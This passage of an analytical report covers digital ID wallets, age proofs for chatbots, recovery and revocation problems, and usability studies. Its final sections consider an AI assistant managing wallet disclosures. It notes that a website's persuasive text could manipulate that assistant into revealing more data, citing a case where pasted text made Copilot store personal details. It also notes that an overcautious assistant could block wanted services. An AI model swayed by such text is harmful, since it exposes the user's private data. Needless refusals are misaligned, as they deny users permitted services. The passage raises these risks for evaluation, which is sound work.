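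None of these options helps someone without a suitable phone. In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union warned that digital driving licences could exclude people who don't own a smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU urges hard questions on mDLs to protect digital ID privacy*. Studies of wallets rarely include these people. Korir and colleagues accepted only participants who had a fairly recent Android phone and a second device such as a laptop, and Zingg and colleagues recruited participants on an online platform. Their results probably understate how hard wallets are to use for the people least used to such technology.

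Google and Apple also have some control over who can use a wallet. The Android prototype of the EU's age app relied on Google's check that an app is genuine. PPC Land reports that the app would have failed this check on other versions of Android, even if users had built it themselves from the Commission's published code. One developer objected that the Commission was pursuing Google for anticompetitive behaviour while making a public service depend on Google's approval. A country could use a different check, but Google and Apple would still have to accept the app into their stores.

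If Alice loses her phone, she will probably expect someone to restore her credentials. In a study by Korir and colleagues, 19 of 30 participants were confident that they would have a way to recover lost credentials, and some assumed that a company kept a backup. But a backup cannot restore credentials tied to the old phone's secure chip, so Alice would have to ask the issuers for new ones. Recovery is harder in some existing systems. *Personhood Credentials* quotes a review of BrightID, an app that uses people's social connections to show that they are unique, which complained that users who haven't set up recovery contacts "cannot get your account back".

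Someone must also cancel the credentials on the lost phone. Celi and colleagues consider the methods for doing this privately underdeveloped and hard to combine with unlinkability. Users may not know that issuers can cancel credentials. Korir and colleagues asked participants whether a bank could control a credential it had issued. The bank could cancel it, but 37 percent said no, 30 percent were unsure and 33 percent said yes.

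Delays come mostly from the steps around the proof rather than from computing it. In Korir and colleagues' study, people typically took nearly four minutes to connect the wallet to a bank, two minutes to obtain a credential and three minutes to use it at another bank. QR codes caused the most trouble, for instance when people scanned them with the phone's camera app instead of the wallet. The participants were new to the prototype and were thinking aloud as they used it, so regular users would be faster. One participant found the wallet easy enough but said that whether they wanted to use it was a separate question.

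People can't use even a fast wallet at a site that doesn't accept it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists wallet proofs among its checks. People who dislike the checks a site does use may look for a way around them. PPC Land reports that sign-ups for Proton VPN, which hides a user's location, rose by 1,400 percent after the UK made age checks mandatory for adult content. We can't tell how many people that was without the starting number.

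### Reasons to identify oneself anyway

People like the idea of sharing less when asked. IDnow, a company that sells identity checks, reports that 63 percent of the consumers it surveyed would be more likely to use the EU wallet if it let them share only what was needed. Sixty-two percent would accept sharing data to prevent fraud, but only 18 percent would for marketing. Only 7 percent had no concerns about the wallet, according to SecurityBrief UK. IDnow has a commercial interest in these answers, and it asked people about a benefit without mentioning the effort it would require.

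Polls on existing age checks also suggest many people would welcome an alternative. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites a survey in which two thirds of Americans were uncomfortable giving social media companies a government ID. In a British poll, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37 percent would prove their age to use social media and 19 percent to use a dating app.

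Chatbots, however, can offer people something in return for being recognised. Zaman and Hoque quote OpenAI's announcement of its newer memory system, which promises "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". To get that, a person needs an account, or at least a lasting pseudonym, and a named account is usually the easiest to set up. Alice could reasonably choose one, because she would benefit from memory every day and might never notice the manipulation it made possible.

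Companies have their own reasons to encourage users to share more data than necessary. Korir and colleagues cite a study of websites that let visitors sign in through a company such as Google or Facebook. Three quarters of the sites requested more data than the login needed.

Some companies may welcome age proofs because they make advertising easier. EU law bans targeted advertising to minors, and PPC Land points out that a verified "over 18" would give platforms a defensible basis for deciding which advertisements to show. A chatbot company could accept the most private age proof available and still use an adult user's conversations to choose what to sell them.

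### Letting an AI assistant decide

Celi and colleagues suggest that people should be able to see and edit a statement before their wallet proves it. A 27-year-old asked for her age could change the answer to "over 25". They also acknowledge that configuring proofs is a burden, and few people would want to do it several times a day. An AI assistant could handle this for them by removing whatever the task doesn't require from each request and asking the user about anything unusual.

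Zingg and colleagues tested a simpler helper without AI, the Credential Assistant, which told people what share of experts, or of other users, would show the requested document to that type of website. With expert advice, people accepted about 7 percent of unjustified requests instead of 15 percent. If 10 million people used the wallet, a 7 percent error rate would endanger the data of 700,000 people, not 70,000 as the researchers calculate. Repeated requests add to the risk. Someone with a 7 percent chance of accepting each unjustified request would have about an even chance of accepting at least one of ten.

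The Credential Assistant gives the same advice for every purchase at a game shop, whether or not the game has an age limit. An AI assistant that was buying the game for Alice could improve on this, because it would have the details of that game, including any age limit.

But an assistant would often lack a clear standard to follow. The 27 experts in the study largely agreed about which requests were unjustified. For many requests that the researchers considered justified, though, only 40 to 60 percent of the experts would have disclosed the document. An assistant that copied the experts' caution would keep Alice from services she wanted.

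An assistant could also make mistakes that nobody catches. When the Credential Assistant showed false user opinions beside correct expert advice, people's error rate rose from about 9 to 14 percent, even though they still made the final decision. If Alice delegates the decision completely, she won't see the request.

The website asking for the data also writes the explanation the assistant reads. In Jarin and colleagues' memory audit, pasted text led Copilot to store more personal details, so a website's text might also influence what an assistant discloses from a wallet. A proper test would count the unjustified requests an assistant approved and the necessary ones it refused, then repeat both counts with websites that tried to persuade it. People's error rates of 15 percent without help and 7 percent with it would be useful benchmarks.

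An assistant with full access to the wallet could also read everything in it, including Alice's exact date of birth, her address and perhaps her prescriptions. If the chatbot company ran the assistant, she would be hiding her date of birth from the company's age check while giving it to the company's AI. A model on her own phone would avoid this, though it would be less capable. She doesn't need AI for a routine age check, because her wallet could follow a fixed rule to tell chatbots only that she is over 18.

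### What designers can fix and what needs rules

The Swedish experiments showed that designers can make it clearer what a proof sends by replacing pictures of whole cards. Designers can also offer more options for selective disclosure. The EFF has criticised California's driving licence wallet for having too few. Zingg and colleagues recommend showing warnings only for important decisions and making them hard to ignore. They also recommend adapting the advice to the user's age, because people under 30 responded more to other users' opinions and older people more to experts. Simpler recovery and fewer QR codes would help everyone who has a suitable phone.

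No design can make a company accept less data than it wants. If a chatbot service requires a full ID, Alice has to hand it over or leave, however well she understands her wallet. The Austrian campaign group epicenter.works warned that draft EU rules on registering companies would let those companies request far more data than they need, according to heise online's *EU Commission undermines data protection of digital wallet*.

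Zingg and colleagues suggest comparing each company's registration with the expert opinions collected for their assistant. Officials could then examine only the registrations with unusual requests. This would catch an excessive request once, before millions of people each had to recognise it themselves. It would work only if officials could also reject a registration because the company didn't need the data. For a general chatbot that has to check ages, the rule could simply require it to accept an "over 18" proof and forbid it to ask for any other document for that purpose.
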